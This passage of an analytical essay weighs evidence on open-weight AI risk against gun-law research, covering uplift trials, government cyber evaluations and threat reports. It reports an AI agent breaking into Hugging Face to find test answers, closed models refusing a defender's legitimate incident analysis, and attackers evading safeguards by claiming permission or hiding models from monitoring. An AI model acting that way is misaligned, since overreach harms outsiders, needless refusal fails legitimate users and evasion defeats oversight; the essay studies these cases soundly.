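The corrected estimates are much less useful as evidence of harm. By these estimates, right-to-carry laws increased aggravated assault by 17%, but also car theft by about 20% and larceny by 21%. Stolen guns and strained police forces might increase theft a little, but an effect this large suggests that the estimates still included the effects of other differences between states. Aneja and colleagues acknowledged that the increases in property crime were anomalous and said their results were not the final word.

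They then tried other years, state data and different control variables. The most consistent result was for aggravated assault, where 11 of 28 estimates were increases that passed a lenient test of significance. If the laws had no effect, we would expect one or two such increases by chance. But the 28 estimates draw on overlapping data, so a single confounder could affect many of them. For 1999 to 2010, after the crack epidemic, the only significant effect in their preferred state model was an increase in murder.

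Checking the panel's work was difficult. The panel had misplaced the programs that produced its estimates, and Aneja and colleagues at first failed to reproduce the estimates. The first published version of their study treated Kansas counties as part of Kentucky in ten years of data, and Moody, Lott and two co-authors found three more errors in it. Aneja and colleagues corrected these and reported that their main conclusions didn't change.

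### What advocates made of "no credible evidence"

The panel judged that the studies could not show an effect, which does not mean there is none. The corrected murder estimate of −1.1% is close to zero, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −15% to +13%. In states with 5,000 murders a year, that means between about 760 fewer murders and 640 more. The interval includes both Lott's estimated decrease and an increase of the same size. To show that the laws make little difference, a study would need a believable comparison and a narrow interval around zero, such as −1% to +1%.

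Many advocates ignored this distinction. The panel had called for more research, but Smith, writing for the NRA, claimed it had found that gun control laws "haven't lowered crime. Period." By the same reasoning, the panel would also have found that right-to-carry laws haven't lowered crime, but Smith relied on Wilson to argue that they save lives.

Gun-rights writers also emphasized Wilson's independence, though they disagreed about what his views had been. Smith reports that Lott thought Wilson was the only member who wasn't anti-gun at the start. But a critic of Scientific American's gun coverage, quoted in the magazine's *More Guns Mean More Violent Crime--or Less?*, says that Wilson had always supported gun control and that only two of 236 National Research Council reports in the previous ten years had included a dissent. That rarity suggests Wilson felt strongly, but it doesn't make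 his reading of the regressions more accurate.

Opponents of concealed carry used the same chapter. Concealed Carry Killers' *Peruta v. County of San Diego Website Used for Opinion* (2010), a copy of a gun-control group's website, lists the chapter as a resource next to a Stanford study linking right-to-carry laws to more violent crime. The chapter undercuts the claim that more guns reduce crime, but it gives no more support to the claim that they increase it.

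When evidence is inconclusive, the outcome of a court case can depend on who has the burden of proof. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, quotes a 2012 federal appeals ruling against Illinois's ban on carrying guns in public. Judge Richard Posner called the evidence inconclusive overall and ruled that the state had failed to justify the ban. If the challengers had needed to prove that public carrying was safe, they would have lost on the same evidence. Amodei and the signatories of the open-weights letter disagree about who should have the burden of proof for AI models.

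### How RAND graded the evidence

RAND began its gun-policy project in 2016. Its researchers reviewed 18 types of policy separately and updated their conclusions as new studies appeared. The first edition of *The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 100 combinations of a policy and an outcome, such as background checks and suicide, and found that surprisingly few had been studied rigorously. RAND generally excludes studies that cannot separate cause from coincidence, such as simple comparisons of states in a single year.

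RAND then grades the remaining evidence on each combination, from weakest to strongest, as "inconclusive," "limited," "moderate" or "supportive." Evidence is inconclusive when findings conflict or are too uncertain to point either way. Rosanna Smart, who co-directs the project, told Governing that supportive evidence means "a relatively large number of studies with consistent and precise findings."

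The 2004 panel told Wilson that no scientific criteria could pick out the correct results from the existing papers. RAND's method assumes only that reviewers can recognize some studies as too flawed to count and then check whether the rest agree. This is more useful to a legislator, who has to decide with imperfect evidence. But agreement among studies is convincing only if their errors could have differed. Most research on carry laws compares the same states over much the same years, and some of the most prominent studies share authors.

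A grade also doesn't measure the size of an effect. Given how uncertain RAND's own 2024 estimates for gun homicides were, its highest grade is best taken to mean that an increase is probable, not that researchers have proved it or know its size.

### From 2018 to the final edition

None of the main conclusions in the 2018 edition of RAND's review concerned concealed carry. For the second edition, published in April 2020, RAND examined 29 studies of carry laws and violent crime from 1998 to 2019, according to the blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The blog still argued that researchers had not established a predictive relationship between the two. The third edition, published in January 2023, was the first to report supportive evidence of harm from shall-issue laws.

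It isn't clear which studies led RAND to change its grade. The new work in those years included two 2022 studies that reported more gun violence, the study of 47 large cities by Donohue, Cai and colleagues and Doucette's comparison of permit rules. Both could plausibly have contributed if they appeared in time for RAND's review. RAND may also have given the 2019 synthetic-control study more weight as later work supported it. VerBruggen, who reviewed the research for the Manhattan Institute in 2022, still considered the question unresolved.

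RAND published the fourth edition in July 2024 and the fifth, the last it has scheduled, in January 2026. The fifth edition uses 207 studies, compared with 67 in the first (RAND, 2026). Those totals cover all 18 types of policy, so they don't show how much the evidence on carry laws grew. In its announcement, RAND highlights stronger evidence that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides, but doesn't give a grade for shall-issue laws.

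We Are The Mighty, a military news site, lists RAND's grades for these laws as supportive evidence that they increase total homicides, gun homicides and violent crime, and moderate evidence that they increase assaults. These are probably the final grades, and they are consistent with the 2023 announcement, but RAND's own table would be stronger confirmation.

The Second Amendment Foundation's *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report* attacked the final edition because the philanthropy Arnold Ventures funded it. The 2004 panel had rejected the same kind of complaint about Lott, and its reason applies equally here. A funder's interests may justify a closer look at how RAND chose and graded the studies, but they can't show that it graded them wrongly.

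For permitless carry, We Are The Mighty mentions only limited evidence of more fatal shootings by police. Parker's study of eleven states that dropped their permit requirements, which she summarized for the Rockefeller Institute, came out about six months after RAND's final edition, too late for RAND to grade.

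## Controlled tests of what AI models add for attackers and defenders

Researchers who study carry laws can't decide which states adopt them, or rerun a state's history under a different law. AI researchers can recruit volunteers, randomly choose who gets an AI model, and give everyone the same task. The group without the model then serves as the counterfactual. If the task needs no people, a tester can run one model against a simulated computer network, reset the network, and run a second model against it.

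An uplift study is an experiment that compares people with and without a model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that "uplift" can mean any improvement in human performance or only one that creates risk. It recommends stating the model, the people, the outcome and the comparison each time.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. That doesn't show that it could help a beginner do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could give beginners that help. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. The study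 randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

The participants worked without instruction for eight weeks on five tasks that represented parts of the process of making a virus. The staff who judged their work didn't know who had used AI. The main test was whether people completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

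The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore consistent with anything from AI cutting novices' success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that AI doesn't help novices repeats the mistake advocates made with the 2004 panel's verdict on carry laws. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

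The other results suggest that AI helped a little. In a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% of people succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. Excluding the others could bias the result, since people may have quit because they were doing badly, but the bias is probably small because the two groups lost almost equal numbers, 13 and 12.

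Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% probability that the true figure was between 0.74 and 2.62. The probability of any benefit was about 86%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices several times more successful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

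### Answers on a screen and plans on paper

AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems with or without AI. Ten alternated between the two conditions, and the other 47 worked in only one. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so people better at using the models might have gained even more.

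Both studies used models from about the same time, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better models can't explain the difference between 4.16 and 1.4. Hands-on skill probably explains part of it, because written advice is a poor substitute for practice. But the first figure measures correct answers, while the second measures completed laboratory work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such estimates directly. At the least, a large improvement in answering questions doesn't imply an equally large improvement in laboratory work.

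In the largest of these studies, 527 people with little scientific training wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Amazon used the study to test a model before release, as Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. Some participants had only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which involved AI.

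The researchers counted an improvement as material only if, for both new and revised plans, it was statistically significant and equaled at least a tenth of the grading scale. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added protections, and a repeat test found no material uplift. Biology showed the least improvement of the four fields, but a standard this strict can miss a small real effect. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

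The chemical results show why a test of the model alone isn't enough. Experts judged that the model had given expert-level instruction for 69% of the chemical plans written with its help, yet those plans didn't meet the standard for material uplift. Participants may have been unable to use good advice, or may have found enough of it through a search engine.

Earlier trials also mostly found no clear effect. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND experiment in which access to a model made no significant difference to biological attack plans. The experiment tested models from the summer of 2023, so its result is now mainly of historical interest.

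### Comparing a new model with one already released

Comparing AI with the internet shows what AI adds, but the marginal risk of a new open-weight model also depends on the models people can already download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare new models with those already available.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that the Beam model's developers ran before releasing it. Ten novices used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model, to write a plan for a dangerous biology task. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3. But 17 of the 20 novices scored zero, so these averages reflect one Beam user who scored about 4 and two Kimi users who scored about 66 between them.

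The developers concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. That goes too far, because they had no group without AI, so they couldn't measure what either model added beyond the internet. The sample is also tiny, so if one of ten people scores above zero, the true share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The trial makes the right comparison for measuring marginal risk, but it would need many more people.

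Even a large trial would test only the version the developer released. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note that people have modified thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Users can also train a model further to add harmful abilities, so a test at release may understate what the model will later help people do.

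### How far open models trail closed ones in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested AI models' hacking abilities since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates how many months open models lag behind closed ones. For each open model, the testers found a closed model with similar results and counted the months between the two releases.

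The tests used 70 narrow tasks, such as finding or exploiting a software flaw. The easiest needed some technical background, and the hardest eight needed at least ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months before DeepSeek's model. In AISI's 2025 tests, open models had trailed by 6 to 10 months.

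The institute also ran The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. The upper end of the institute's estimate of 4 to 7 months comes from this result.

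DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse in the simulated attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't among the best hacking models even then. For long attacks, the estimate therefore describes only the better of the two open models. AISI considers the simulated attack results weaker evidence than those from the narrow tasks, because it had fewer simulated networks to test on.

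The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost 28 cents on narrow tasks that both always solved. Low prices let an attacker try more often, but extra attempts help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

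The testers did nothing special to improve the open models' performance, so they probably underestimated it slightly. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made the attack easier than a real one. The results also cover only hacking, so they can't show how far open models trail in biology.

A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. The closed models that matched GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro came out before April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were some of the largest jumps AISI had measured. If open models stay six months behind through such a jump, the difference in ability suddenly widens, then shrinks just as quickly six months later. Anyone using the lag to estimate waiting times in Commey's model would need to say which level of ability they meant.

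### Kimi K3 and its successor

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before publishing its weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers the simulated attack and ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw into a working attack. The exact ExploitBench scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

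| | GLM-5.2 (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Leading US models (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chooses | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. If each attempt had a one-in-ten chance, someone who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, though in a real company the early failures might alert the defenders. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it a foothold.

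The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. For an attacker who can't get around the American safeguards, the relevant comparison is between Kimi K3 and a restricted closed model, so a weaker open model may add more to what that person can do than the table suggests.

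Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in October, and its weights in November. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The institute concluded that the lag had "broadly held" since July while open models had become more capable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, gives a slightly longer estimate of the lag, but for a different model, GLM-5.3, which was the best open model in that analysis.

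Closed models also kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards off, these two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network had stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in.

Developers' choices affect the lag too. Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). If the cut made the model worse at hacking, the lag would otherwise have been shorter, and a less cautious developer could shorten it without any technical advance.

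### When the same AI attacks and defends

All these hacking tests measure only attack. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) compares attack with defense using 23 matches between AI teams on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team received an identical machine with security flaws. One AI agent defended it while another attacked the opposing team's machine, and every agent used Claude Sonnet 4. Matches lasted 15 minutes, and teams lost points if their services went down.

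This is close to Zuckerberg's thought experiment, in which everyone has equally good AI. The defenders also had an advantage that Saxe emphasizes, control of the system under attack. They could log in with full privileges, while the attackers started with only a network address. These are the results for the 46 teams, with the counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Outcome | Teams | Share |
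|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender fixed a flaw and kept everything running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders fixed flaws significantly more often than attackers broke in. But that advantage disappeared when the defenders also had to keep their services running, as any hospital or bank must. Of the 11 matches with a winner, three were decided by what the attackers captured and eight by which team kept its services running better.

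Balassone and colleagues found no significant difference between the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' 23.9%, but that is weak evidence that attack and defense are evenly matched. With 46 teams, the data are consistent with anything from a 14-point advantage for defenders to a 22-point advantage for attackers. Even this range may be too narrow, because it treats the teams as independent, and both teams in a match had the same machine. Gun studies have a similar problem when they treat counties that share a state law as independent.

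The comparison also depends on what counts as success. Fixing one flaw doesn't always keep an attacker out, since the attacker may use another flaw or get in before the repair. By the strictest measure, keeping the attacker out, defenders succeeded about half as often as attackers, though this difference wasn't statistically significant either. Some of the defenders who succeeded were lucky that the attacker found nothing.

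Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. This is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the test. Using current models would also make the results more informative, because Claude Sonnet 4 dates from May 2025 and better models may not improve attack and defense equally.

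### From test results to the number of victims

Volunteers in an uplift study aren't a sample of the people who would attempt an attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* distinguishes lone attackers, who gain mostly information, from organized groups, which have the skills and equipment to use it. Experts working for a state may improve by a smaller percentage than novices, but that smaller improvement could matter more. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial, argues that studies of experts will be much harder to design. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

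An invented example shows how much the number of attackers and the speed of repairs matter. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year, each with a 20% chance of success, so 200 succeed. A new model then doubles that chance against unrepaired systems, while attacks on repaired systems fail. If defenders use the model to repair 60% of systems in time, 400 attacks hit unrepaired systems and 160 succeed. If they repair only 30%, 280 succeed. If they repair 60% but the model also leads twice as many people to attack, 320 succeed. The model has the same effect on an attacker's chance of success against an unrepaired system in all three cases, so even a perfect measurement of that effect couldn't show whether break-ins will rise or fall.

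Both sides also adapt after a release. Companies that expect more attacks may install updates faster or disconnect old machines, which would reduce the harm. Attackers may switch to companies that haven't taken these steps, as Mexican car thieves switched to unprotected Fords. A test on a single network can't detect this switching, because it gives the attacker no other target.

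## Records of open-weight models in use

Researchers need records of real attacks to learn what attackers and defenders do outside controlled tests. The broadest review of these records is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations. The report found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI to attack computer systems. It concluded that AI is helping to increase the speed and scale of attacks, but that its effect on their frequency is unknown.

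Their summary of the same chapter is more cautious and calls it uncertain whether AI has increased even the overall scale of attacks. The difference may come from the mix of attacks, because their view of AI's part varies by type:

| Type of attack | Reported change | AI's part, according to Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Identity-based attacks up 32% in the first half of 2025 | Very likely contributed |
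| Theft of data and passwords | Attempts to steal credentials up 23% | Limited, and probably less important than other causes |
| Turning software flaws into working attacks | Faster than before | Apparently contributed, but probably less than other causes |

These are expert judgments rather than estimates. The reports they are based on show that attacks rose and that some attackers used AI, but not how many attacks would have happened without AI.

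Better detection can also look like more crime. Suppose criminals break into 1,000 companies in each of two years, and the share of break-ins noticed rises from 40% to 60%. The count would rise from 400 to 600, an apparent increase of 50%, though only detection changed. If break-ins instead rose to 1,500 in the second year, but AI helped attackers hide so that defenders noticed only 27%, the count would stay at about 400 and miss the increase.

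When Bengio and colleagues published their review in February 2026, nobody had reported a real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish, but the first such report came in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent that reached some internal datasets and credentials. To find out what the agent had done, the company's staff had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the logs contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

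The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers, which kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials inside the company. They estimate that AI let them finish in hours what would usually have taken days. In a later technical account, Hugging Face named the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The models had "refused a large part of that work", which suggests they helped with some of it.

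This case is good evidence that closed models can fail a legitimate defender in an emergency. The same team tried both kinds of model on the same task within days, so differences in skill or budget can't explain the result. Listing exposed credentials quickly helps a company replace them before anyone uses them, but Hugging Face didn't estimate how much damage GLM-5.2 prevented this way.

Hugging Face is also an unusual victim. Its business is hosting open models, so it had the staff and computers to run one at short notice, and a commercial reason to publicize the success. A hospital in the same position might have had no closed model that would help and no means to run an open one.

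Even for Hugging Face, open weights were only one possible remedy. Developers of closed models could make them refuse less often, or could give verified investigators special access. OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to such a program after the attack. If Hugging Face had joined earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2, although it would still have had to send sensitive logs to a provider. Hugging Face recommends that defenders have a capable model ready to run on their own computers, but says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

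SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, cited the case on July 19 to argue that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do. This is an argument for reducing refusals, which developers could do without publishing any weights. In SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*, the security executive Randolph Barr emphasized that the attacking agent had no restrictions, while safeguards blocked the defenders' work.

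On July 21, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own closed models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and not a criminal using an open-weight model. The company had reduced the models' safeguards for an internal test of hacking ability, and they broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. The incident provides no evidence of harm from open weights, and it shows that keeping weights private doesn't by itself stop a model from attacking outsiders. It also can't show whether wide release helps defenders more than attackers, because one success for defenders is not evidence of how often attackers benefit.

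### Open-weight models in threat reports

AI developers and security companies regularly publish threat reports on attacks and misuse they have discovered. Many of the 2025 and 2026 reports describe attackers using AI, but clear cases involving open-weight models are rare.

One of the clearest records comes from Google's September 2026 report. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), Google suspects that UNC6508, a group with ties to China, broke into other organizations' cloud accounts and ran an open-weight model there. This hid the group's activity from the companies that monitor commercial models. Investigators may have found the model only because it was running on a victim's account, and they would probably have found much less if the group had used its own computers.

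Researchers at Talos, Cisco's security group, had a rarer source, logs from the attackers' own machines. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes what the attackers typed into tools such as Claude Code and Gemini. Most of the attackers got past the safeguards, often just by claiming to have permission. One attacker gave up on a model that refused and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. Biasini doesn't identify the uncensored model, but it was probably a modified open-weight model, since people often make uncensored versions that way.

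The Talos logs have mixed implications for marginal risk. The attacker who switched models shows that a refusal may delay someone very little if an uncensored substitute is available. But if most attackers can get a closed model to help them, an open model adds less to what they can already do. Biasini also found that results depended heavily on skill. Novices produced working malicious programs with limited functions, while experts built sophisticated ones.

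These attackers had an easier time with closed models than Hugging Face's investigators did, probably because attackers can reword a request until it sounds harmless, while the investigators had to submit the actual attack logs. If so, such safeguards can hinder defenders more than attackers. One company's experience and a collection of logs from careless criminals can't show how common that is.

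In many other cases, the type of model is unknown. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* described a criminal group's program for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Google was highly confident that the criminals had used AI, because the program contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. It didn't think they had used its own model, Gemini, but the code's style isn't enough to identify the model they did use.

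By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was reporting that attackers increasingly used frameworks in which several AI agents work together with little supervision. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that these frameworks speed up multi-stage attacks. A framework is the software that directs the models, so recognizing one doesn't reveal whether the models are open or closed. Hugging Face's investigators, for example, could tell roughly what kind of framework had attacked them, but they had to learn from OpenAI which models it had used.

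### Why private copies are missing from the records

Providers of closed models can search their logs for misuse, but no developer has logs of what people do with private copies of an open-weight model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* therefore warns that open-weight models allow "unmonitorable misuse". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that after a release, developers can't observe how people use the model, detect patterns of abuse, or trace misuse to its source. This admission is especially credible because Z.AI, which makes GLM-5.2, helped write the framework.

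A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the reports. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and another 100 use open ones. Providers catch 30% of the first group, and investigators identify 3% of the second. Closed models will then appear in 30 of the 33 published cases, or 91%, although only half the attackers used them. Correcting the figures would require knowing both detection rates, but private copies leave no log from which to calculate the rate for open models. Threat reports therefore undercount attacks, unlike gun surveys, which may overcount defensive uses by including some that never happened.

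Providers of closed models don't see everything either. Google's May report describes attackers who register accounts automatically or buy anonymous access through intermediaries. But a provider that finds misuse can act on it. PromptSpy, a malicious Android program, sent descriptions of the victim's phone screen to Gemini and received instructions. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it. If the program had used a model on the attacker's own server, Google would have had no Gemini account to disable. Building the model into the malicious program would also avoid this control, but Bengio and colleagues considered the models of early 2026 too large for that.

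Without logs, defensive uses also go unrecorded. A company that quietly repairs its software with a private copy of a model appears in no threat report, and GLM-5.2's role at Hugging Face is public only because the company chose to disclose it. Comparing the number of reported attacks with the number of reported defensive successes therefore wouldn't show which side gains more from open weights.

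*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update published that November, notes that people have trained many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or ignore their safeguards. A count of such models, like a count of carry permits, doesn't measure actual use.

Very large disasters are harder to miss, because victims notice them whatever the attacker's tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) observes that open-weight models hadn't yet caused widespread catastrophic misuse, but warns against treating this as "evidence of safety". That warning is slightly too strong. If open models caused one catastrophe a year on average, three years without one would happen only about 5% of the time (exp(−3)). But if they caused one every three years on average, a quiet three years would happen about 37% of the time (exp(−1)). The absence of disasters is therefore evidence against frequent catastrophes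 but not against rare ones. This evidence also comes mainly from the weaker models of those years, so it is little guide to what Kimi K3.1 Pro might make possible.

### Attacks before and after a software flaw becomes public

Some older research on software flaws avoids part of this bias because it records attacks at the target, whatever tools the attacker used. When someone publishes a flaw, attackers and defenders learn about it at the same time, much as they both receive an open-weight model when it is released. Defenders can then install a patch if one exists, while attackers can look for unpatched computers.

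In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraș searched records of files downloaded on 11 million computers for malicious files that exploited particular software flaws before those flaws became public. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret, for an average of 312 days. After the flaws became public, attacks on them increased, in some cases by as much as 100,000 times.

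That increase is much larger than anything in the gun studies, but it measures attacks rather than successful ones. Patching can offset it only if very few computers remain unpatched. Suppose publication multiplies attacks by k, attackers choose computers at random, and patches always work. If a share u of computers is still unpatched, the number of successful attacks changes by a factor of

k × u.

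Successful attacks therefore fall only if u is less than 1 / k. If attacks double, the share of computers left unpatched must be below half. If attacks rise a hundredfold, it must be below 1%, and if they rise 100,000 times, below 0.001%. But each secret attack may do more harm than a later one, since a spy with a secret flaw is likely to save it for valuable targets.

Some of the increase might also have happened without publication, since the spread of attacks may lead researchers to discover and publish a flaw. The 18 flaws are not typical either, because attackers had found all of them useful before anyone published them. The study shows that a very large increase in attacks can follow publication, but not that it usually does.

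### How patches and advance warning changed the result

*Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), by Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang, used honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to attract and record attacks. It compared attacks on flaws that were still secret, public flaws without a patch, and public flaws with one. On average, the flaws with patches attracted the most attacks.

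That doesn't mean the patches made things worse, because software companies may patch the most dangerous flaws first, and attackers would be drawn to the same ones. After Arora and colleagues accounted for the time since each flaw and patch had appeared, they found that patching an already public flaw reduced attacks. Patching a secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, probably because attackers could learn about the flaw from the patch, and the attacks then gradually declined.

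This matters for the claim that AI will protect people by finding and repairing flaws. If a model finds a thousand secret flaws, each patch may start a small race between attackers and the people who need to install it. Repairing the flaws may still be right, because attackers might find them anyway and the spikes in attacks fade. But the benefit depends on how quickly people install the patches. Honeypots can't measure this, because they record attempts against decoys rather than harm to real organizations.

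In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), Sam Ransbotham, Sabyasachi Mitra and Jon Ramsey tested something closer to a defender-first window. They studied companies that buy information about software flaws from the people who find them. Such a company tells the software's maker and can protect its own customers before the public learns of the flaw. Using two years of security alerts, the researchers compared the purchased flaws with flaws that became public in other ways. The purchased flaws were less likely to be attacked, and the attacks on them were fewer and spread less widely.

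The result suggests that giving defenders information early can reduce attacks, even though critics feared that the information would leak. But the buyers chose which flaws to pay for, and those flaws may have been less attractive to attackers anyway. Early access also worked here for one flaw at a time, and the software maker knew exactly what to fix, whereas defenders who receive an AI model early must first find the flaws themselves.

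An open-weight release also differs from the publication of a flaw in that a good patch ends the danger from one flaw, while a model can keep finding new ones, for attackers and defenders alike. Attacks are now harder to count, too. According to Forlini, the agent that broke into Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. A honeypot study might count a similar campaign as thousands of attacks, while a study of victims would count it as one.

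Since these studies, attackers have also become much faster at turning published flaws into working attacks, while automatic updates have made it easier for many people to install patches promptly. The sizes of the effects in the studies are therefore a poor guide to what an AI release would do today. The pattern is more useful. Attacks spiked when a patch revealed a secret flaw and were fewer when defenders had advance notice. This modestly supports giving defenders a model first, and gives little reason to expect releasing one to everybody at once to reduce attacks.

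## Studies that could test whether open release is safe

Parker could study permitless carry by comparing states that dropped their permit requirements with states that kept them. An open-weight release leaves no such comparison group. When Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, 2026, attackers and defenders everywhere could download them on the same day.

A national ban wouldn't give researchers a good comparison group. If Belgium banned Kimi K3, Belgian companies would stop using it, but criminals elsewhere could still use it against those companies. Comparing Belgium with its neighbors would therefore show the benefits of the release but miss most of its harm. Researchers also can't study the effects of ending a release, as they could study the effects of repealing a carry law, because nobody can withdraw the weights.

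New closed models also come out at almost the same time as open ones. DeepSeek released its open V4 model on April 24, 2026, eight days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and 17 days after Anthropic announced that selected companies had access to Claude Mythos Preview. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding software flaws, counted 89,749 newly published flaws from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier. Few of the records name the tool that found the flaw, so a before-and-after comparison couldn't separate the open model's effect from that of the closed models.

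Researchers can still look for narrower comparisons, where a release affects some software, attacks or people more than others.

### Software projects that adopt AI repair at different times

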